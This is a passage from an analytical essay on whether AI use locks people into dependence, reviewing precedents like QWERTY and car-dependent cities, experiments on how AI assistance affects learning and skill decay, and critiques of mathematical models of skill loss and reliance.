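Their objection seems right as far as it goes, since nobody has good evidence that typists lose much by using QWERTY. But it concerns how bad the winning layout is, and the loop between typists and employers could have operated even if the two layouts were equally good. For decades, people have been able to change the keyboard layout on their computers in seconds, yet nearly everybody who types in English still uses QWERTY. The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to retrain, for a gain that may be close to nothing.

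Writers on AI often use only the first half of this story. *AI & Human Behaviour* (Behavioural Insights Ltd, 2025) argues that habits of using AI can harden into institutional lock-in, and cites QWERTY as an example of early adoption entrenching an inferior standard. Habits may harden this way, but QWERTY is weak evidence that the result would be harmful. To show harm, someone would have to measure how well people could do under the alternative, including the cost of switching to it.

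Standards can also change quickly if everybody moves together. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, after about four years of preparation. No driver could have made that change alone. It helped that most Swedish cars, the most durable and expensive objects on the road, already had the steering wheel on the left, which suited the new rule. *The dynamics of cultural systems* describes the earlier combination of left-hand steering wheels and driving on the left as a mismatch that made overtaking less safe.

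### How cars became necessary

Cars are a closer precedent for AI than keyboards, because the alternative to driving was walking, an older way of getting around that needs no machine. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described how cars can gain a "radical monopoly" by changing a city so much that people can no longer get where they need to go on foot. This can happen even when dozens of companies make cars, whereas in an ordinary monopoly one company sells all the cars but people can still walk.

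Roads made it practical to live farther from work, on cheaper land. Shops followed the houses, and the parking around them pushed buildings farther apart. Fewer people lived within reach of each bus stop, so buses ran less often. Although nobody had banned walking, households that would have preferred to live without a car eventually needed one to buy food.

There is good evidence for the first step. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007), the economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated that each new highway through a central city in the United States reduced that city's population by about 18%. Growing suburbs might have attracted highways rather than the other way round, so Baum-Snow relied on the routes in a 1947 plan that the government drew up largely for military and long-distance travel. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of central cities fell by 17%. Baum-Snow estimated that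 it would have grown by about 8% without the interstate highways.

The same could happen with AI if offices closed their counters and telephone lines because most people dealt with them through an agent. Competition between AI companies would not help someone who wanted to do without an agent. The comparison is weaker for work that people do at their own desks, because a colleague who drafts a letter with AI does not stop anyone else from writing one without it.

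Seoul has partly reversed its dependence on cars. The city had covered a stream called the Cheonggyecheon with a road and, by the 1970s, built an elevated highway above it. The road and highway together carried about 168,000 vehicles a day. By the early 2000s the highway was deteriorating, and repairs would have cost around 100 billion won. The city instead demolished the highway and uncovered the stream, which took 27 months, from July 2003 to the autumn of 2005, and cost about 386 billion won, or more than $300 million at the time. In 2004 the city also reorganised its bus routes, gave buses their own lanes on major roads and combined bus and subway fares.

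The traffic did not simply jam the neighbouring streets, as many people had feared it would. But the share of trips in Seoul made by car fell only modestly, from about 27% in 2002 to about 24% in 2010, and the better buses probably explain much of that drop. Removing the structure took just over two years, but the change in how people travelled was still incomplete after most of a decade.

The decision was easier because the highway already needed repairs. The money spent building it was gone either way, but keeping it would have meant paying for the repairs, so demolition cost about 286 billion won more than keeping the road. A company has a similar opportunity when its servers wear out or its AI contract comes up for renewal.

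Seoul also had an extensive subway before it removed the highway, so many drivers had another way to travel. A low-density suburb with no railway and few buses would have to build the alternative first, and its houses might stand for another 50 years in places where people need to drive. An office that has kept a few people who can do the work without AI is in a position similar to Seoul's, but an office that has let them all go would have to recruit and train replacements before it could switch off any of its AI.

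## What AI use does to unaided skill

Keeping a few people who can work without AI protects an office only while they keep that ability. If they use AI every day, their unaided skill may decline, and each decline makes AI more attractive. But someone who does poorly without AI may have lost the skill, may never have learned it, or may not be trying. Practice should restore a lost skill, a beginner needs full training, and better pay might be enough for someone who is only reluctant.

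### Practising with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers assigned each class to practise with books and notes, with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutor version of that chatbot. The tutor's instructions contained the solution to each problem and common student mistakes, and told it to give hints but not the answer.

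Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group on the exam. The book group averaged only 32 out of 100 on the exam, so the 17% gap is 5.4 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

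The plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems it usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. Its logical errors had no significant effect on how much it harmed students' performance on the matching exam problems, and its arithmetic errors had only a weak effect. The harm therefore more likely came from copying, which also fits the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which makes copying more tempting.

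Unaided performance can drop within 15 minutes of starting to use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. About half had an AI assistant in a sidebar, which had been given the solutions in advance. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems, which everyone had to solve alone.

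| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first gap, 17 points, is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, because weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second version, the researchers used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

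In that second version, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. This looks like the Turkish result, but here people chose how to use the AI. The few in the AI group who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. They were probably more motivated or better at fractions to begin with, although the pretest, which had only three easy problems, did not show it.

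Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. During a 20-minute middle phase, some participants could ask a simulated AI for the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and the researchers set the penalty for each request at either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Everyone worked alone before and after this phase.

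People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if AI use slows learning. However, the difference between no help and cheap help passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level). The groups were also equally accurate at the end, though the people who had cheap help were slower.

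People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved slightly more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. One extra minute of work before asking, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. Wu and colleagues did not assign people to think for longer, so the association may only mean that people who were learning well had less reason to ask.

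Similar evidence comes from professional work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a new programming library with or without AI. They found that those with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. According to Engineer's Codex, the experiment had 52 participants, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz.

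None of these experiments shows people losing a skill they had before. In the logic puzzles, all three groups got better. The people without AI learned more because they had more practice, or more useful practice.

### When AI help improves skill

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for writing. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on clear professional writing. One group then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that instantly produced an improved version, a second group practised alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

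The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. A day later the advantage was 0.41. A language model scored the letters on the principles from the lesson. Human readers agreed to some extent, choosing the AI group's letters for an interview in 54% of comparisons, against 50% for people who had practised alone. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

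Another experiment compared practice with AI to feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. The AI group's unaided letters scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editor group's, but human readers were equally likely to pick writers from either group for an interview.

A further experiment suggests that the tool worked because it showed people a good example. Some participants only looked at a letter that the AI had improved, without being able to edit it. They learned as much as those who practised with the tool and spent over two minutes less. A good example from a textbook might have worked too.

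AI has also helped in mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems, and those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes two randomised trials in which AI improved students' results as part of live online tutoring. In one, a human tutor reviewed the AI's replies.

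### Why the results differ

Whether an AI tool gives answers or hints can't fully explain its effect on learning. The Turkish experiment is consistent with answers harming learning and hints protecting it, but people still learned from the cover-letter tool, which did the entire task for them.

One difference is whether an answer shows how to produce it. A good cover letter shows how to write one, because its short sentences and clear layout are visible, but an answer such as 7/12 doesn't show a student how to solve a fraction problem. For this reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their result extends to maths and programming.

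The other difference is what the AI replaced. People who practised cover letters alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all, so little was lost when an AI tool replaced this practice. But people who did the fraction problems or logic puzzles alone saw the correct solution after a mistake or at the end of each puzzle. This was useful practice, which people missed when they copied an answer.

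| Task | What the AI gave | What people without AI had | Unaided result of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Answers, about half of them right | Books and notes | Worse |
| School maths | Hints | Books and notes | About the same |
| Fractions | Right answers on request | The solution after each mistake | Worse |
| Logic puzzles | Part of the answer, at a price | The solution after each puzzle | Perhaps slower learning |
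| Cover letters | A full improved version | One suggested improvement | Better |

AI seems to harm learning when it replaces practice that would have taught people something, and to help when it shows them something they would not have worked out alone. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and no single experiment has tested it by varying both factors. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in AI's effects by subject, length of study or type of learning task, which is some evidence against the explanation.

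Even a good design can fail if students don't use it as intended. INSEAD Knowledge describes a twelve-week chess course in which some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. They asked about five times per game in the first week and eleven times by the last, although they understood that they would learn less. Similarly, a student who finds the hint-giving tutor annoying can open an ordinary chatbot in another window, though the Turkish students could not because staff were watching.

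### Losing a skill

The main evidence that AI erodes skills people already have comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

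*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the season might have differed between the two periods. The review's search found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

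Lack of practice does not explain the fall very well either. The doctors still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period, compared with 42 in the first. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. The study's conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, refers to "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". A habit of looking less carefully would probably be easier to correct than a lost ability to recognise an adenoma.

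Some colonoscopy researchers see no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or working out which step came next.

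This matches research on unused skills in general. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 measurements from 53 studies of people who learned a task and then stopped doing it. The average loss was almost nothing right after training and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. At that point, the average person performed about as well as someone at the 8th percentile had when training ended. People lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and they lost skill faster at tasks that demand accuracy than at tasks that demand speed.

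In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a curve to these results in which skill declines quickly at first and then levels off. The half-life, or time to reach half of the eventual loss, was about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. On this curve, someone who completely stops doing a cognitive task would undergo 35% of the eventual loss in a month, 73% in three months and nearly all of it in a year. For a physical skill, the figures are 18%, 44% and 91%.

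These numbers are for complete disuse, often of a skill people had only just learned. A lawyer who drafts with AI still reads contracts and corrects drafts, and may have twenty years of practice. Her skill should fade more slowly than the curve shows, and some of it may not fade at all.

### Getting it back

How much a lost skill matters depends on how long it takes to relearn. The oldest evidence comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s and relearned them later. After a month, relearning a list took him only about a fifth less time than learning it had. In 1962, Edwin Fleishman and James Parker found much better retention in people who had trained for weeks on a task resembling flying by instruments. After a break of up to two years, the trainees had lost little skill, and they regained it within minutes of starting again.

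Most work that people now do with AI falls somewhere between memorizing nonsense syllables and steering. It has a structure that people can understand, which should help them relearn it, but it is mostly cognitive, and cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Nobody seems to have measured how long programmers or doctors take to recover their skills after relying on AI.

If people relearn quickly, lost skill contributes less to lock-in than it does in some models. Frigerio and colleagues, for example, assume that skills return as fast as they fade, but a person who once knew how to do the job might relearn it faster than they lost it. A trainee who has always used AI would need as long as any other beginner. So the classroom experiments may matter more in the long run than the colonoscopy study, even though they show only slower learning.

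None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would be to give people AI for several months, take it away and keep testing them until they stopped improving. Lira and colleagues tested people again after one day, and Liu and colleagues tested them only in the first few minutes without AI. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites the Turkish results as preliminary support for a model of nearly irreversible skill loss, but those exams came straight after practice, so they cannot show whether a deficit lasts.

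There is even less evidence about whole populations, since no study has observed a population pass a tipping point in AI use and fail to return. Krakauer proposes testing for hysteresis in individuals by raising and then lowering the same person's access to a tool.

### Unable or unwilling

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, participants could skip problems, which then counted as unsolved. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems after losing access to AI, compared with 11% for the control group. The AI group solved about 71% of the problems it attempted, and the control group about 83%. If the AI group had skipped only 11% and solved the extra problems at the same 71% rate, the 17-point gap in final problems solved would have been about 11 points. Skipping also accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap in the other two experiments.

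That is probably an overestimate, because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could also have been due to chance. Participants earned the same no matter how many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist. Someone whose job depended on the answer would presumably try harder.

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After a few instant answers, five minutes of arithmetic feels like a lot of work, so people turn to AI again, which makes the next problem feel like even more work. This feedback loop would not require any loss of skill, but they did not test whether it occurs.

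The developers who held back tasks from METR's second trial may have lost some unaided skill, but holding back tasks shows only what they preferred. If they had accepted the same tasks at the old rate of pay and finished them without AI as quickly as they used to, their skill would be intact.

METR's timings went from 19% longer with AI to 18% shorter, but they don't show whether the tools got better or developers got worse at working alone. If the tools had not improved at all, tasks without AI would have to take about 45% longer than before to explain the whole change. That is hard to believe, since the tools improved a great deal over the same period, but a smaller loss of skill could easily go undetected. So could a change in the tasks, since the developers held many back.

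Reluctance to work without AI is enough to keep adoption high, since a developer who won't work without it uses it just as much as one who can't. During an outage, however, the reluctant developer would get on with the work, while the other would have to wait for the AI to come back.

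## Models of one person and one tool

Three mathematical models published in 2026 describe the feedback loop between lost skill and reliance on AI. To compare them, let s be a person's unaided skill, from 0 to 1, and d be their reliance, the share of the work they hand to the tool.

### From availability to collapse

Krakauer's model also includes the availability of the tool, A, which runs from 0 (never available) to 1 (always available). Skill and reliance change at the rates

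s' = r(1 − d)(τ − s) − μ · d · s

d' = β · A · σ · (1 − d) − (α(1 − A) + ε) · d

The first equation describes how practice builds skill and forgetting erodes it. People learn from the steps they do themselves, a share 1 − d of the total, at a rate set by r. Their progress slows as they approach τ, the highest skill that practice with this tool allows. Skill fades in proportion to d, the share of steps they hand over, at a rate set by μ.

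In the second equation, the first term draws people towards the tool. The pull is stronger when the tool is more available and when σ is larger. σ works like a switch that depends on skill:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^(12(s − 0.5)))

It is close to 0 for a skilled person, close to 1 for an unskilled one, and one half at a skill of 0.5, which Krakauer calls the temptation threshold. The last term describes people moving away from the tool, either because the tool is unavailable, at rate α(1 − A), or for their own reasons, at rate ε.

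Krakauer sets r = 1, μ = 1.2, β = 3, α = 1, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. These are illustrative values, not estimates from data. At an availability of 0.6, they lead an expert with a skill of 1 to hand over about 1% of the steps. That much reliance supports a skill of 0.99, so the expert stays an expert. At an availability of 0.95, the same reasoning leads somewhere else:

| Skill | Reliance it leads to | Skill that this reliance supports |
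|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 13% | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 22% | 0.74 |
| 0.74 | 49% | 0.47 |
| 0.47 | 92% | 0.07 |

In the model, skill and reliance change at the same time, but taking them in turn shows why the decline in skill speeds up. Early losses are small because σ barely responds to them while skill is high. Once skill nears 0.5, each further loss makes the person much more inclined to use the tool.

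### Two tipping points

If availability rises slowly from zero, a trained person stays skilled until availability reaches about 0.87, when skill collapses to about 0.07. Skill then recovers only if availability falls below about 0.38. Between these two tipping points, both the skilled and unskilled states are stable. At an availability of 0.6, for example, one person can have a skill of 0.99 and another a skill of 0.19 with the same tool.

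Skill collapses with little warning. Just below the upper tipping point, it is still about 0.91 and reliance is only about 8%, so an employer who tested staff every year would see nothing alarming. Recovery is more gradual at first, with the dependent person's skill climbing to about 0.44 as availability falls, before it jumps back to a high level.

The upper tipping point depends heavily on ε, the rate at which people put the tool aside for reasons of their own. If ε is 0.3 instead of 0.1, a skilled person stays skilled even when the tool is always available, but someone who starts with no skill still becomes dependent at any availability above about 0.45. So whether experts are at risk depends on ε, which nobody has measured.

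An extension of the model adds a cost for acquiring and maintaining skills. As this cost rises, the two tipping points move closer together, and they merge at about 0.86 on Krakauer's scale. Above that value, skill depends only on the tool's current availability, so there is no sudden collapse or lock-in. But skill is then mediocre even without the tool, at about 0.7 or less.

The evidence for two stable states is thin. Krakauer rates it as moderate and indirect, and most of it comes from aviation, where pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the automation. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but not of a second stable state.

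### Prior learning and opaque tools

Between the tipping points, what people learned before they got the tool determines whether they become dependent on it. In Krakauer's simulations, someone who never learned the task becomes dependent once the tool's availability exceeds about 0.38, while a well-trained person stays independent until about 0.87. Krakauer therefore recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents. A school could test the model by giving two groups of students the same two courses in opposite orders, one starting with the skill and the other with the tool. If the model is right, the groups should end up in opposite states.

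When availability is above 0.87, prior learning only delays the collapse. Krakauer gives no way to measure availability, so it is hard to say whether a chatbot on every phone is above or below 0.87. Many adults can still do sums by hand although they have carried a calculator in their pocket for years. Either a pocket calculator has an availability below 0.87, or the model overestimates how much skill trained people lose.

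Krakauer also distinguishes complementary tools, which leave users with a lasting skill, from competitive tools, which leave users worse off when the tools are gone. An earlier essay, Nautilus' *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives the abacus as an example of a complementary tool, because experts can eventually calculate on an imaginary one. Mechanical calculators and satellite navigation are examples of competitive tools.

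In Krakauer's 2026 model, the difference depends on the tool's transparency, τ, which is the fraction of its workings that a user can reconstruct in their head. Krakauer puts it at 0.93 for a map and 0.25 for satellite navigation. If transparency is below the temptation threshold of 0.5, practice cannot keep skill above that threshold, and everyone, including experts, becomes dependent.

This result is mostly built into the equations. A navigator with a skill of 0.9 who owns a satellite navigation device but never switches it on has zero reliance. The first equation then reduces to s' = r(0.25 − 0.9), which is negative, so in the model the navigator gets worse by practising without the device. Krakauer restricts the model to people who always work with tools, and assumes that they learn only through the tool. The simulations of opaque tools also cap each person's starting skill at the tool's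 transparency, so they include no experts. A longitudinal study that Krakauer cites found that spatial memory declined more over three years in people who used satellite navigation more. That is evidence that heavy use does harm, but it doesn't show that prior skill fails to protect against it.

Krakauer's classification lists language models twice, according to how people use their output. With the paper's illustrative numbers, someone who reconstructs and checks the output can reach a skill of about 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a map. Someone who accepts the output uncritically can reach almost no skill, because the model behind it is far too large for anyone to hold in their head. This fits the experiments on learning, in which the effect of AI depended on how people used it.

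### When everyone chooses between skill and outsourcing

Krakauer also models a population in which each person either keeps a skill or outsources the task to a tool. If y is the share who keep the skill, it changes at the rate

y' = y(1 − y)(V_O − V_I)

V_O is the cost of outsourcing and V_I is the cost of keeping the skill. The skill spreads when V_O is greater than V_I. In one set of values, keeping the skill costs 11.2, mostly from learning it, while outsourcing costs 1.6 if the tool works and 14 if it fails. People in the model weigh bad outcomes more heavily than their average cost would justify, so a failure rate of about 25% is enough to make outsourcing as unattractive as keeping the skill.

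The failure rate is zero if everybody outsources and 60% if nobody does, on the assumption that a tool with few users is less reliable. The rate passes 25% when about 41% of people keep the skill. If more people than that keep it, everyone ends up learning it, and if fewer do, everyone ends up outsourcing. With these values, outsourcing always has the lower average cost, so if people cared only about average costs, it would be the only stable outcome.

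Krakauer concludes that a society can get trapped in dependence even where broad competence would be preferable. With these values, however, the skilled population is the one trapped in the worse outcome. Each person loses 11.2 when everybody is skilled. When everybody outsources, the tool never fails and each person loses 1.6. To produce the trap Krakauer describes, the game would need to include some harm that it leaves out, such as a rare failure that hits everybody at once.

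The tool could also become less reliable as skilled people disappear, perhaps because fewer are left to catch its mistakes. Outsourcing would then get riskier as it spread, and the population could settle at a mixture of people who outsource and people who keep the skill.

### Who sets the goal

Krakauer's most ambitious claim is that a person can lose control over goals as well as skills. Krakauer defines the agent as whichever party chooses the goal and the way to reach it. A student who asks an AI how to pass a chemistry exam has already chosen a goal, whereas asking which subject to study makes working out the goal part of the task.

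Suppose the AI is at least as good as the student at remembering and carrying out steps, and better at working out what to aim for. The student then gets a good result soonest by letting the AI decide. Krakauer assumes that control goes to whichever party would reach the goal sooner, so the AI gains control and the student becomes its instrument. To take control back, the student would have to learn the AI's whole way of choosing, which is too large for a person to learn. Krakauer therefore calls the change irreversible, but elsewhere in the paper calls it only "difficult to reverse".

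People often keep control of decisions that somebody else could make faster. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing as much medicine as the surgeon, and a student can ignore an AI's advice without being able to reproduce it. Taking back control may lead to worse choices, but it doesn't require matching the AI's knowledge. The argument also depends on the right goal existing before anyone chooses it, which is doubtful for a choice of career or subject. The claim is better read as a warning about following advice out of habit.

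### Learning that depends on the skill that remains

In Krakauer's model, a person with no skill who stops using the tool starts learning at full speed. Park and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that people with little skill left learn slowly. Their equations are

s' = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − d) − β · s · d

d' = d(1 − d)(γ(K − s) + δ · d)

The Greek letters have new meanings here. α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The learning term contains s + ε, so learning is slow when skill, s, is low, but the small constant ε (0.01) keeps it from stopping. K is the AI's capability, where 1 matches a fully skilled person. Reliance grows when the AI is better than the person and when other people already rely on it, and γ and δ set the respective strengths of these two effects.

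Park and colleagues took the idea from bacteria that live inside aphids. The host supplies what the bacteria used to make, and over time the bacteria's genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580. Lost genes of this kind do not come back. The comparison is loose because a person who loses a skill can relearn it from a book or a colleague.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at different levels of AI capability. Average skill stayed above 0.8 as long as capability was below 0.80. It was 0.594 at a capability of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The decline was steepest near 0.85, where an increase of 0.01 in capability reduced skill by about 0.12. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both the prey and their predators.

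They then tested two remedies at a capability of 0.90. When everyone had to do 20% of tasks without AI, average skill after 200 steps was 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but people with a skill of 0.305 have still lost most of what they could do. Skill stayed above one half only when people did 40% of tasks without AI.

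The 20% rule also works better in these simulations than it would if AI could do everything, because they assume that AI can handle only 70% of tasks. With the paper's rates of learning and forgetting, lasting skill requires people to do at least 37.5% of their work unaided. If people do the 30% that AI can't handle, and the rule reserves a fifth of the rest for them, they do 44% of their work unaided. The first equation then gives a long-run skill of roughly 0.3. If AI could handle every task, people following the rule would do only 20% of their work unaided and would have almost no skill in the long run.

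The other remedy is for the AI to be unavailable some of the time. Skill ended at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, 2.7 times the 0.127 reached with a perfectly reliable AI. Each failure made everybody do the work themselves, so the failures served as mandatory practice at unpredictable times. The model omits the damage failures would do and assumes that people work through an outage instead of waiting for it to end.

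*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how far to keep a worker engaged in an AI-assisted task. A worker who is less capable than the AI loses skill when the AI does the task alone, and gains skill by staying involved and by taking over when it fails. If the rates of learning and erosion are equal, a worker whose AI fails 25% of the time needs to be engaged 80% of the time to keep the same skill. If the AI fails 1% of the time, the worker needs to be engaged 99% of the time. So a firm with a very reliable AI cannot count on occasional failures to keep its staff in practice.

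### Testing the threshold of 0.85

At any AI capability below 1, a fully skilled person is better than the AI and has no reason to rely on it, so the state with full skill and no reliance is stable. That state disappears only when capability reaches 1, so the equations do not contain a tipping point at 0.85. The state with no skill and complete reliance is stable at every level of capability.

Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random variation in the simulations, which pushes some people over the line between the two states. But the simulated people also start close to that line, with a skill of about 0.8 and a reliance of about 10%. From there, the equations lead to collapse at a capability of 0.85 even without randomness. If people started with full skill and 5% reliance, they would return to doing all the work themselves, so the figure of 0.85 depends as much on the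 starting point as on AI.

The main test against data uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the skill equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and with three parameters it explained 94.6% of the variation. They had no data on how much schoolwork students handed to machines, so they used the share of people with internet access. All of the scores predate ChatGPT. Much of the variation is between countries, and the equation needs a starting score for each country, which the count of three parameters presumably leaves out. The fit treats reliance as an input, so it cannot test the second equation, which the threshold depends on.

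Scores have fallen further since the fit ended. The average for OECD countries, which are mostly rich, fell from 472 in 2022 to 463 in 2025, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. If the fitted rates are per year, an average country with 90% of its people online should lose about 1.5 points a year. The actual fall from 2018 to 2025 was about 3.7 points a year. School closures during the pandemic and AI may each explain some of the difference, but internet access explains little, because most people in these countries were already online by 2018.

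In PISA 2025, students who said they did not use AI to draft writing assignments scored higher than those who said they did (OECD, 2026). This may be because weaker students are more likely to ask AI for a draft. Even so, answers like these would be a better measure of reliance than internet access.

The paper's own measurements of AI capability also cast doubt on its threshold. Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four professional benchmarks by human experts' scores. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold, or 0.83 with a less generous estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024. If the threshold were real, people's skills should have been collapsing for more than two years in any work they freely hand over to AI.

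The expected decline in skill depends on how much people delegate. Park and colleagues estimate from the colonoscopy study that skill fades by 2% a week. At that rate, someone who delegated everything would lose half their skill in about eight months. Few people delegate everything, which may be why no study has observed such a collapse. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence covers the speed of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

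Their claim that dependence is practically irreversible has a similar weakness. In one place they estimate that relearning from nothing to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units. That estimate equals 1/(αε), which does not account for learning speeding up as skill returns. Solving the skill equation with the AI removed gives about 92 units. Under complete reliance, full skill would take 153 units to fall to 1%.

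### Giving up a skill knowingly

The people in these two models never look ahead. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that somebody who foresees everything may still accept the loss. In their model, a person's output and skill follow

output = (1 − d)s + (m + b · s − c · d)d

s' = k(1 − d − s)

The first term of output is the work people do themselves, and the second is what they produce with AI. Here m is the part of AI's contribution that doesn't depend on the user's expertise, b is how much expertise adds to it, and c makes heavy use less productive. Skill moves towards 1 − d at speed k, so someone who relies on AI for 20% of the work ends up with a skill of 0.8.

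If m = 0.8, b = 1, c = 0.15 and k = 0.3 per year, and a fully skilled worker values next year's output about 10% less than this year's, the worker's best choice is to use AI for about 17% of the work. Output rises by 13% at once, then falls as skill fades, returning to its original level after five years and settling almost 4% below it. The worker still values this outcome slightly more than not using AI, because the losses come later and so count for less. Warning the worker about skill loss would not change the choice, which already takes that loss into account.

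A worker who makes this choice freely cannot be worse off, by their own judgment, than they would be without AI, because they could have chosen not to use it. But with the same numbers, if an employer pushed AI use above a third of the work, the worker would have been better off over a whole career without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

Managers may push AI use that high because they plan to leave. In an example with somewhat different values, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. At the manager's level, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. The manager gets the early gains and has left by the time most of the losses arrive. Workers may also value their skills for reasons the employer ignores, such as being able to get another job. Caosun and Aral expect workflows that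 erode coding skill to meet more resistance from software engineers in a city with many employers than from those in a company town.

Whether losing skill leads to more AI use depends on b. If b is above 1, experts gain the most from AI, so a worker who loses skill has less reason to use it, practises more and recovers. Everyone ends up at the same skill level. If b is below 1, the least skilled gain the most, so losing skill leads workers to use AI more. When this effect is strong enough, workers split into two groups. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, those who start with less than a third of their potential skill lose all of it, while those who start with more eventually reach their full potential.

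This bistability arises even though the people in the model foresee everything. As in Krakauer's model, prior learning decides the outcome. When a manager with a shorter horizon sets the trainees' AI use, the dividing line rises, and some trainees lose their skill who would have become experts if they had set their own use. The model also suggests a rough check, which is to compare how much juniors and experienced staff in an office use AI for the same tasks. If the juniors use it more, AI is probably replacing expertise, and the office is at more risk of a split.

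Improvements in AI also raise m by making it more useful. Once m − c exceeds 1, AI alone produces more than a fully skilled person working without it. Workers then lose their skill but not their output, and high adoption reflects AI's superiority more than lock-in. Similarly, in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more help from AI always lowers long-run skill because it replaces effort. But it lowers productivity only if the loss of skill outweighs AI's direct contribution, which doesn't happen when skill hardly decays.

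Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces a person's skill, which the experiment with cover letters contradicts. Their model also tracks only one skill, so if a programmer gets worse at writing code but better at designing systems, it records only the loss. A dependent worker in their model can recover just by practising without AI, regaining half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years with the values above.

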